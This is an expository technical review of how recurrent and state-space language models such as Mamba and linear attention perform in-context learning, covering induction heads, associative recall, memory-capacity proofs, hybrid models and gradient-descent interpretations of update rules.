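# In-context learning and induction-like mechanisms in state-space and recurrent language models

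## In-context learning, induction heads and recurrent memory

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as a trained model's ability to acquire and apply new associations from the input alone, without any further change to the weights.

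A few-shot prompt contains a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one. For example, given "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", a capable model continues with "lait", the French for milk, even though the prompt doesn't name the task. Completing a repeated name is a simpler case. In an example from *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), a text contains "Harry Potter", and when "Harry" appears again, the model should predict "Potter" by copying from earlier in the text. A model could have learned a famous name in training, but it can only get an invented surname from the context.

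Most explanations of in-context learning come from work on transformers, the dominant design for language models. Their central operation, softmax attention, compares each token with all stored earlier tokens, so the memory they need grows with the text. Recurrent networks instead store what they keep of the past in a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. They include state-space models, such as Mamba, and linear-attention models. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some softmax-attention layers. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), large hybrids now match pure transformers and are much more efficient to run.

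Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The first is accuracy on few-shot prompts for particular tasks. The second is the fall in prediction loss from early to late tokens in ordinary text, which they score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. This second measure covers every use of context at once, but for that reason it does not isolate any specific skill.

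### Associative recall

Associative recall reduces the repeated name to symbols. The input lists random key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must return that key's value. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, give the sequence

A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2

followed by the query C, to which the answer is 7. The pairings change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them in training does not help.

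Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, noticed that this test was too easy. Gated-convolution models, which mix tokens through long learned filters and elementwise multiplication, solved it perfectly and still trailed attention on real text. The older versions posed one query at a fixed position, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Their replacement, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), poses several queries per sequence, at varying positions, and their experiments draw on a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. After the pairs

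A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

the queries A, C, F, E and B call for 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Formally, for each position i the model must check whether the same token occurred at some earlier position j and, if so, output the token at j + 1.

Two related tasks are copying and selective copying. In copying, the model must reproduce a whole string once it reaches a delimiter. In selective copying, the tokens to reproduce are scattered among filler at random spacings, so the model cannot succeed by counting positions.

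### The induction head, token by token

An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a transformer layer. At each position, the head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current query with the keys at all positions so far and outputs an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, and it depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model has read the tokens "Harry", "Potter", "smiled", "Harry" and must predict the fifth.

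1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1. Position 2 now carries two pieces of information: the token here is "Potter", and the token before it was "Harry".
2. The same head does this everywhere. Position 3 receives "preceded by Potter" and position 4 receives "preceded by smiled".
3. In the later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "Harry". It forms its keys from the information about predecessors, so the best match is position 2. Position 1 holds "Harry" itself but does not match, because no "Harry" came before it.
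4. The head copies the value at position 2, which represents "Potter", and so raises the model's score for "Potter" as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It also causes errors when a token is followed by something different from before. Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

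The circuit needs two layers because the key at "Potter" has to depend on the token before "Potter", and in a single layer of ordinary attention it depends only on "Potter". Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by blending each key with the key of the preceding token, in a proportion that the model learned. With this change, one-layer transformers learned in context, which they otherwise hardly do. Many recurrent layers have a comparable mechanism built in.

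### How each layer writes and reads

In what follows qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the query, key and value at token t. Softmax attention appends kₜ and vₜ to its store and reads out

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ),

where both sums run over all tokens up to t.

Linear attention drops the exponential and the division. The output becomes Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, and this sum splits into a part that involves the query and a part that does not. The network can accumulate the second part in a matrix S, one token at a time:

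Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) introduced this form in *Transformers are RNNs*, adding a function φ that transforms queries and keys and a running sum that normalises the output. They pointed out that the φ needed to reproduce softmax exactly has infinitely many dimensions. Therefore, no finite matrix of this kind can reproduce softmax attention on every input.

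A forget gate multiplies the old state by a factor αₜ between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ.

A pair written ten tokens ago has by then shrunk by ten such factors. The read-out stays the same, as it does for the delta rule. That rule, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, brought into linear attention, first retrieves what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only the correction:

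Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ.

The step size βₜ, again computed from the current token, sets how far the new value replaces the old one. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) lists Gated Linear Attention as having a forget gate with a separate factor for each channel, DeltaNet as having the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention as having both.

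Mamba came from a different tradition, the state-space models of control theory, and its equations look different at first. It treats each channel of the input as a separate stream of numbers xₜ, with a state hₜ of N entries:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ.

A is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries, so the exponential is a decay factor. Bₜ, Cₜ and Δₜ depend on the current token. In earlier state-space models such as S4 they were constants, so the model could not treat a name differently from filler. Δₜ is the selection gate. A large Δₜ clears the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a Δₜ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

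Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest case (one state entry, A = −1, B = 1) the update becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, the gate used in older recurrent networks. This result assumes the discretisation stated in their paper. Lahoti and colleagues document that the released code of Mamba and Mamba-2 instead uses the simpler formula given above, which weights the new token by Δₜ, so the two weights need not add up to one.

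Mamba is close to linear attention with a forget gate if C is treated as the query, B as the key and x as the value. The main difference is that in Mamba one quantity controls both writing and forgetting.

Most of these architectures also contain a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few just before it. Lindqvist and Orvieto apply one of width four to queries, keys and values before the recurrence:

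uₜ′ = c₀uₜ + c₁uₜ₋₁ + c₂uₜ₋₂ + c₃uₜ₋₃,

with a separate set of learned coefficients for each channel. At the token "Potter" the filter can build the key from "Harry" and leave the value as "Potter". A single recurrent layer then writes the pair Harry–Potter into its state, and a later "Harry" reads it out. The filter thus does the work of the previous-token head. It helps transformers in the same way: Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a simple convolution lets a one-layer transformer solve MQAR. They also found that Mamba's core layer tolerates the removal of its convolution, so the filter cannot be the only route to recall. Mamba-3 dispenses with it and adds a term for the preceding token, together with learned biases, to the state update itself.

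### Two overlapping keys

A small example shows how these memories differ. Each memory receives the key k₁ = (1, 0) with value v₁, then the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with value v₂. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6.

Linear attention stores k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ. Because the two keys overlap, querying with k₁ returns v₁ + 0.6v₂, and querying with k₂ returns v₂ + 0.6v₁.

The delta rule with step size 1 writes the first pair unchanged. When k₂ arrives, the memory already returns 0.6v₁ for it, so the rule writes v₂ − 0.6v₁ under k₂ instead of v₂. The query k₂ now returns 0.6v₁ + (v₂ − 0.6v₁), which is exactly v₂. But the query k₁, which returned v₁ before this second write, now returns v₁ + 0.6(v₂ − 0.6v₁) = 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂.

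| Memory | Query k₁ returns | Query k₂ returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | v₁ + 0.6v₂ | v₂ + 0.6v₁ |
| Forget gate, α = 0.5 | 0.5v₁ + 0.6v₂ | v₂ + 0.3v₁ |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂ | v₂ |
| Softmax attention | 0.60v₁ + 0.40v₂ | 0.60v₂ + 0.40v₁ |
| Softmax attention, queries ten times longer | 0.98v₁ + 0.02v₂ | 0.98v₂ + 0.02v₁ |

Softmax attention also blurs the two values at first, but a transformer can sharpen the contrast by learning queries with larger norms. This doesn't help linear attention, because a larger query scales both terms equally. Making the keys orthogonal does remove the interference. But as Schlag and colleagues observe, a d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal keys, so a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited number of associations without interference.

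### A recurrence written as attention

Any of these linear recurrences can also take the form of a table of weights between tokens. For Mamba, write aₜ for the decay exp(ΔₜA) and bₜ for ΔₜBₜ, and start from an empty state:

h₁ = b₁x₁

h₂ = a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

h₃ = a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Reading out with Cᵢ shows that token j enters output i with the weight

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢᵀ(aᵢ aᵢ₋₁ … aⱼ₊₁)bⱼ,

and that later tokens have no weight at all. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived this matrix and adapted tools for inspecting transformers to it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) folds the short convolution and the output gate into the same matrix, so that it covers a whole Mamba layer.

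The resemblance to attention has limits. Entries of M can be negative, and the rows need not sum to one. The weight between two tokens depends on every token in between, because each contributes a decay factor. Ali and colleagues also estimate that a Mamba layer produces roughly 100N times as many such matrices as a transformer layer has heads. Most importantly, the rewriting is algebraic and holds for an untrained network as much as for a trained one, so the existence of M is no evidence that a recurrent model contains anything like an induction head. Such evidence would have to come from the weights in M after training.

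### Three accounts of in-context learning

According to the induction-head account, these heads, together with versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in transformers. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training when the benefit of later context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss). Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models correlational. If the account is literally true, a network without attention heads must either have little in-context learning or get it from another source. A looser reading, which is easier to test, is that a recurrent network that learns in context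 should contain an induction-like mechanism, meaning any internal process that binds a token to its predecessor and later uses that binding to continue a repeated pattern. Disabling this mechanism should then remove most of the network's in-context learning.

On the gradient-descent account, the forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) trains a small model on the examples in the prompt. A typical test lists pairs x and y that obey a hidden linear rule, then asks for the y of a new x. Recurrent layers suit this account because their state is a matrix of weights that changes with each token. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) notes that a purely additive learning rule gives linear attention, and *Images as Weight Matrices* (2022) matches the value, key and write strength of the delta rule to the target, input and learning rate of a training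 step. If the account is right, lacking softmax attention should not hurt a network on such tasks, and its errors should follow from its update rule, as they do in the two-key example. However, the formal match only shows what a layer can compute, and a trained network may use the layer for something else.

The Bayesian account starts from the training objective. Suppose each training text comes from one of many hidden sources θ, such as a topic or a task. The prediction with the lowest expected loss then averages over sources, weighting each by its probability given the text so far:

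p(next | context) = Σ_θ p(next | context, θ) p(θ | context).

Examples in a prompt shift these weights, and in-context learning follows without any special mechanism. Any sequence model that trains well enough should approach the same predictions, so architecture should matter only where it prevents this, most obviously by limiting memory. To predict a biased coin, a model needs only the counts of heads and tails, which a small state can hold. For MQAR it needs the pairs themselves, and their number grows with the context. Recurrent networks should therefore nearly match transformers on the first kind of task and fall behind on the second once their state fills up. This account constrains a model's outputs but not how the model computes them, so it is compatible with either of the others.

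### Same behaviour, same algorithm, same circuit

A claim that a recurrent model learns "like a transformer" can mean that the two behave the same way, producing the same outputs from the same inputs, ideally including the same mistakes. It can mean that they run the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps, such as binding each token to its predecessor and then matching the current token against those bindings. Or it can mean that they contain the same circuit, with corresponding components connected in the same way.

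Test scores can establish shared behaviour, but claims about algorithms and circuits each need their own evidence. To test a claim about an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, replacing one internal activation with its value from another input. If they swap in the stored binding from a text about Harry Truman and the model then answers "Truman", the binding causes the output. To support a claim about circuits, they must also locate the components and trace the connections between them.

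Researchers use the term "induction heads" in different ways, which blurs these distinctions. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads as attention heads that, on repeated random tokens, attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its score. They connect this behaviour to the two-layer mechanism in detail only for small models. Gu and Dao use "Induction Heads" as the name of a task. Their two-layer Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, solved the task perfectly on sequences of over a million tokens. This result is impressive, but it is evidence only about the model's behaviour.

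Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a well-tuned one-layer Mamba learns associative recall, while a one-layer transformer does no better than guessing. Mamba's training curves also showed no clear sign of the sudden drop in loss that accompanies induction heads in transformers. A one-layer Mamba can therefore match the behaviour of a two-layer transformer without sharing its induction-head circuit, which spans two layers. The two might still use the same algorithm, because a short convolution can bind neighbouring tokens within a single layer, and training curves are only indirect evidence of the algorithm a network uses.

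## Proofs about how much a fixed-size memory can recall

A one-layer Mamba can learn associative recall, but no recurrent network with a fixed-size memory can keep performing it as the context grows without limit. This limit follows from a counting argument and holds whatever circuit the network uses.

In the copying task, a recurrent network with a b-bit state can be in at most 2ᵇ configurations when the delimiter arrives. That configuration determines everything the network writes afterward, because its only further inputs are its own outputs. The network can therefore produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. If there are more possible strings than that, at least two lead to the same configuration, and the network copies at least one of those two incorrectly.

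In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) turned this into a bound on the error. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ strings of length L. If all are equally likely, a network with b bits of state copies at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Vᴸ of them correctly, and its error rate exceeds one half once b is below L log₂V − 1. A random string of 300 letters carries about 1,410 bits, so a network with a 1,400-bit state, only about 10 bits short, would copy at most about one such string in a thousand.

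The theorem holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per update, so a larger network with the same state has the same limit. It also covers linear attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that one linear-attention head of width d is a recurrent network with d² + d numbers in its state. At width 64 and 16 bits per number, the state holds about 66,600 bits, enough for roughly 4,300 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

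The argument assumes finite precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole book. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) prove without this assumption that softmax attention has an exponential advantage in width when a model must look up an item by its content.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings by constructing one. The first layer gives each position a code for the last n tokens. The second layer finds the earlier position with the same code and copies the token that followed it. This is an induction head that matches n tokens instead of one. It can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the string, which happens in random strings with probability below L²/Vⁿ. For a string of 300 random letters and n = 5, that is under 0.8%.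 The model's width grows only with the logarithm of L, but its memory grows in proportion to L, as the counting argument requires, because attention stores every token.

### Retrieving one item

Copying is an extreme test because the network must remember the whole string. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved that the same limit applies to recurrent networks when they have to output only one token. Their tasks include associative recall, returning the i-th token of the context, and deciding whether a token occurred more than t times.

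The proof splits the work between two people. The first runs the network over the context and hands the final state to the second, who feeds in the query and reads off the answer. The first person does not know the query, so the state must contain the answer to every query that might come. For a context of n tokens, this takes memory proportional to n. Any recurrent network whose state grows more slowly than n fails once the context is long enough. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and dimensions solves all these tasks, provided its numerical precision grows with log n.

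Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, does not remove the limit. The second person can also carry out those steps, starting from the same state, so they add computation but no information about the context. Under a standard assumption from complexity theory, Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of constant size can solve some problems only if it writes intermediate steps before answering.

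The limit also affects problems that do not look like retrieval. One is deciding from a list of edges whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. Suppose the list first attaches every node to one of two hubs, according to a string of random bits, and ends with an edge between nodes k and k + 1. The graph is a tree only if those two nodes are attached to different hubs. A network that answers correctly for every k must therefore remember each node's hub, or at least which consecutive nodes have different hubs. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network whose state grows more slowly than the graph cannot solve the tree problem with any chain of thought, while a transformer can solve it by writing out a walk through the graph.

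All these proofs depend on the query coming last. If it comes first, the network can hold the query in its state and ignore everything that doesn't match. Jelassi and colleagues tested both orders by training models to find a short sequence in a string of up to 30 tokens and continue it. Mamba handled longer strings perfectly when the query came first but did poorly on them when the query came last.

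### A recall circuit for Mamba

The counting argument gives the minimum memory that recall needs, but it doesn't show how a recurrent layer could use its memory well. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a circuit for a simplified one-layer Mamba. The simplification removes the gates, decay and nonlinearities, leaving linear attention preceded by a short convolution. D is the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents a token), and N is the state dimension. For a context with the pair C 7 and a later query C, the circuit works as follows.

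1. The layer makes two copies of each token's vector. The convolution leaves one in place and shifts the other by one position, so that at "7" the layer has both "C" and "7".
2. It compresses the vector for "C" from D to N numbers and uses the result as the key.
3. It multiplies the key with the value "7" and adds the product to the state.
4. When "C" appears again, the layer compresses it in the same way and uses it as the query. The query matches the stored key, so the state returns approximately the vector for "7".
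5. The model compares this vector with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and outputs the closest one.

If D and N both equal the vocabulary size, every token can have its own dimension and recall is exact, but a vocabulary of 50,000 would need a table with 2.5 billion entries. The compressed version works because a random projection to a few dimensions nearly preserves the dot products between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly orthogonal keys, as Schlag and colleagues observed, but the number of nearly orthogonal keys it can hold grows exponentially with d. Koren and colleagues compare these projections to hash functions, which turn long keys into short codes that rarely collide. Unlike an ordinary hash table, the state spreads each fact over all its entries, so the facts overlap.

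This overlap causes errors, and their size determines how large the model must be. When the model reads out a fact, the correct token gets a score of about 1. Each of the F facts in the context also adds a little noise to the score of every wrong token. The noise from one fact is the product of an accidental overlap between keys, with variance 1/N, and an accidental overlap between values, with variance 1/D. Its sign is random, so over F facts the variances add up to about F/(ND). The correct token has to beat V − 1 rivals, and the largest of that many random scores typically lies about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. Recall therefore becomes likely when

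1 > √(F/(ND)) · √(2 ln V), or equivalently ND > 2F ln V.

For typical contexts, the product of state and embedding size must grow in proportion to the number of facts F, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size V. Guaranteeing recall in every context requires a larger product, because in the worst case all the noise has the same sign. Koren and colleagues prove that a size growing with the square of F log V is sufficient for this guarantee.

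### The recall formula in numbers

With a correction for noise from the matching fact itself, the predicted share of correct answers is

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(aF + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The constant a is 1 for a single query. For MQAR it is about 5/4, because random filler between the queries forms accidental key-value pairs that also enter the state.

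With a vocabulary of 1,024, 16 facts, a state dimension of 16 and a = 1, the second term is 3.72 and the first reduces to √(D/2). The two are equal at D ≈ 28, where the model should get half the answers right. At D = 65 the first term is 5.70, so the model should get Φ(1.98), or about 98%, of the answers right.

| Embedding dimension D | Single query (a = 1) | MQAR (a = 5/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14% | 11% |
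| 28 | 51% | 42% |
| 45 | 85% | 77% |
| 65 | 98% | 95% |

For a single query, doubling the number of facts to 32 moves the halfway point from D ≈ 28 to D ≈ 42, while doubling the vocabulary moves it only to about 31. A larger state can't fully make up for a small embedding, because the first term approaches √D as N grows, so the formula never reaches one half when D is below about 14.

Koren and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to any recurrent network, including the full Mamba. In their version of the task, half the vocabulary serves as values. Specifying 16 random values out of 512 takes 16 × 9 = 144 bits, and the state must store all of them because any value may be queried. In general, the state needs about F log₂(V/2) bits, or slightly fewer if some errors are acceptable. At a fixed number of bits per entry, ND must therefore grow at least as fast as F log V, the same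 rate the circuit achieves.

The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ in absolute size. A model with D = 65 and N = 16 has 2ND = 2,080 numbers in its state, because the layer doubles the embedding dimension internally. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up over 200 times the 144-bit minimum, so the proofs do not rule out a much more compact code.

### Checks on trained models

Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models over a grid of D and N values, using 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024. The accuracy of the simplified models followed the formula closely. The full Mamba's accuracy curve had the same shape, but the formula matched it only after they halved the value of a to fit the data, so the formula describes the full model well but has not been derived for it. In larger tests, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell somewhat faster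 with vocabulary size than the formula predicts.

On MQAR, adding layers helped as much as enlarging the state by the same factor. Accuracy was about 38% for one layer with N = 12, two layers with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3.

They also looked for the circuit in the trained weights. Many weight matrices can implement the same computation, so they examined combinations of matrices that stay the same across these variants. In simplified models trained on MQAR, these combinations compared the current token with the stored predecessors and returned the token that came next, as the circuit requires. The state looked like noise, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary recovered the table of facts.

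In an ablation on a smaller task, with 16 facts and a vocabulary of 128, accuracy stayed at 100% without decay, gate or activation function, and with a convolution of width two. Without any convolution it fell to 6%, which is what a model gets by guessing among the 16 values in the context. Okpekpe and Orvieto, by contrast, found that Mamba's core layer tolerates the removal of its convolution. The results may differ because Koren and colleagues removed the convolution from a layer that had already lost its other components, and the full layer may be able to use one of those to bind neighbouring tokens.

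The circuit handles changing facts badly. When a key appeared several times with different values and the model had to return the latest one, a one-layer model did no better than picking one of the stored values at random. A two-layer model solved the problem. Koren and colleagues suggest that the first layer reads the old value and the second writes the difference between old and new. The delta rule does both in a single layer.

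### Adding attention

Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single transformer layer on top of a constant-size linear recurrent network lets it solve all their retrieval tasks without chain of thought. With chain of thought, the hybrid can carry out any polynomial-time computation. However, the added layer stores every token, so the hybrid no longer has a fixed-size memory.

Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, asked what a hybrid can do when its attention covers only a window of recent tokens. One of their tasks is a different version of selective copying, in which the latest number in the text tells the model how far back to look. In the sequence

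a b #3 c d e f

the answer is d, the third token from the end. The number can be anything up to K, and it may lie far back in the text.

A purely recurrent model must keep the last K tokens in its state, because any of them might be needed. By the counting argument, this takes about K log₂M bits in total across all its layers, where M is the number of ordinary tokens. In a pure transformer with windowed attention, the latest number may lie outside the window. Cooper and colleagues proved that the windows of all its layers together must span a length proportional to the whole text. A hybrid of one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer avoids both problems. The Mamba layer carries the latest number forward, and the attention layer uses it to pick the right token from a window of about K tokens.

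The counting bound still applies to the hybrid, since its window holds those K tokens. Its advantage over the recurrent model is that it needs fewer parameters, because an attention window can grow without new weights, whereas a larger Mamba state requires larger weight matrices. The hybrid uses less memory than a transformer with full attention but is no more capable.

Trained models showed the same pattern. Hybrids with about 2,000 parameters solved the task perfectly, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. Hybrids with attention first, however, did no better than pure models. On a harder task, where the model had to assemble a key from binary digits and then look it up, the hybrid got just over 50% and the pure models stayed below 40%. So a proof that a small hybrid can solve a task doesn't mean that training will produce one that does.

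*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves a stronger separation with a task called state-based recall, in which the model has to follow a series of swaps among pointers and then retrieve the value at one of them. The recurrent layer can track the swaps and the attention layer can look up the value, so a hybrid with the two layer types in either order solves the task. A recurrent network alone cannot do the lookup. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits, then a transformer alone cannot track the swaps, even with full attention.

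### What training finds

An impossibility proof holds for every setting of the weights, so no training method can overcome it. The positive results are weaker because they show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them. Koren and colleagues wanted to measure capacity, so they trained each model from several random starting points and reported the best result. An average run does worse, particularly near the capacity limit.

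Models can also fail well within the theoretical limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundred times fewer examples than Mamba. When trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while a transformer whose attention heads used the position scheme from the proof was nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. The counting bound cannot explain this gap, because Mamba models of this size can store far more than 1,410 bits in their state. The transformers seem to have learned a general copying procedure close to the one in the proof. Their accuracy began to fall when a test string contained the same run of five or more tokens twice, as expected if they found their place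 in the string by matching about five tokens.

Wen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of retrieval and context length in larger models. They tested a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, and Mamba and hybrid models distilled from it, on questions that required information from two of up to eight paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the Mamba model's accuracy fell most as their number grew, and a hybrid with only four attention layers did much better. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so length alone did not explain the decline.

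The proofs also assume random strings, which are the hardest to compress, whereas ordinary text is more predictable. If a model needs only 4 bits per token to encode ordinary text, instead of the 15.6 bits of a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same state can hold almost four times as many tokens. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by asking pretrained models to copy passages of web text, first as written and then with the words in random order. Shuffling reduced copying accuracy for both transformers and Mamba, but more for Mamba, and even the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, copied no shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. Compression can't fully explain the difference between the architectures, however. On the unshuffled passages, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, still beat the largest Mamba by a wide margin, although Mamba's state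 had enough bits to store the text.

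## Proofs about which learning rule a recurrent layer applies to its context

A model whose state is large enough to hold the whole context can still predict poorly, because the update rule determines what the state keeps of each example. For some simple tasks, theorists have worked out which rule a recurrent layer can apply, and in one case which rule training leads to. Their standard task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt lists N pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a hidden vector of d numbers that changes from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new input x_q, and the model must predict w·x_q.

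### One gradient step as a read-out

A programmer could solve this task with ordinary gradient descent, starting from a guess W for the hidden vector and reducing the average squared error on the examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

If W starts at zero, the term W·xᵢ drops out, and the prediction for the new input after one step is

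ŷ = ΔW·x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ (x_q·xᵢ)yᵢ.

This is the output of linear attention, Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ, with xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x_q as the query. The layer's weights can absorb the constant η/N.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave explicit weights that make a one-head linear-attention layer compute this step. They then trained such a layer on random prompts with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. It reached the same loss as one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate, and its weights matched the constructed ones up to a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged.

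This layer has no softmax, so it is also a recurrent network. Its recurrent state is the running sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which equals the gradient step up to the factor η/N. A central result of the gradient-descent account of transformers therefore applied to a recurrent network from the start. The equivalence is cleanest for one layer. When von Oswald and colleagues stacked layers to improve on plain gradient descent, each example's update used all the others, including later ones, which a network that reads left to right cannot do.

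A single step is a crude way to learn because the right learning rate depends on the prompt. For the one-dimensional rule y = 2x, one step on the examples (1, 2) and (1, 2) gives W = (η/2)(2 + 2) = 2η, so the right learning rate is 1. One step on (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives W = (η/2)(2 + 8) = 5η, so the right learning rate is 0.4. The layer's learning rate is fixed after training, so it can only be a compromise between such prompts.

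### The delta rule as an online step

Online gradient descent takes a separate step for each example as it arrives. For a memory S that should return vₜ when queried with kₜ, the error on the current pair is

ℓₜ(S) = ½‖Sᵀkₜ − vₜ‖², with gradient kₜ(Sᵀkₜ − vₜ)ᵀ.

Subtracting βₜ times this gradient from the old state gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ,

which is the delta rule. After the update, the error on the current pair is 1 − βₜ‖kₜ‖² times what it was before. A step size of 1/‖kₜ‖² removes the error completely, and only then, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) points out, does the update fully project out the old content stored along that key. A step size above 2/‖kₜ‖² makes the error larger.

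With the step size 1/‖kₜ‖², the delta rule learns y = 2x from either prompt. The first pair moves the state from 0 to 2. The second pair, whether (1, 2) or (2, 4), then produces no error, so the state stays at 2. When keys have more than one dimension, one example is not enough, because each update corrects the state only along the current key. According to *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag and colleagues brought the rule into linear attention to relieve the limited memory capacity of purely additive updates.

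*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) lists other update rules that are also gradient steps, but on different losses. For plain linear attention, the loss is the negative dot product between the retrieved value and the target value. This loss has no minimum, so the layer adds the same amount however well it already stores the pair. Mamba-2's forget gate corresponds to an extra penalty on the size of the state, and Gated DeltaNet combines such a penalty with the delta rule's squared error.

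We learn little from the statement that a recurrent layer performs gradient descent unless we also know the loss and what the layer uses as keys and values. For example, the delta rule learns the prompt's task only if the trained network supplies the task's inputs as keys and the task's outputs as values.

### What training finds in a one-layer Mamba

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved what a single Mamba layer learns when trained from random weights. Each token contains an input and its output. The proof assumes that the inputs and the hidden vector are Gaussian and that the outputs have no noise. It also requires a state dimension of at least about d², a small learning rate and a prompt length at least proportional to d. The decay matrix A is fixed at −1 on its diagonal, and the selection gate Δ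 is fixed at (ln 2)/N for every token. Training changes only the weights that produce B and C, which act as keys and queries.

Under these assumptions, the weights approach their final values exponentially fast. The relevant part of the state, projected back into the space of inputs, then follows

hₜ = αhₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)c yₜxₜ, with α = 2^(−1/N),

where c is a constant close to 2 for long prompts. The model predicts approximately hₙ·x_q at the end of a prompt with n = N examples. Its expected loss, half the squared error, is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N).

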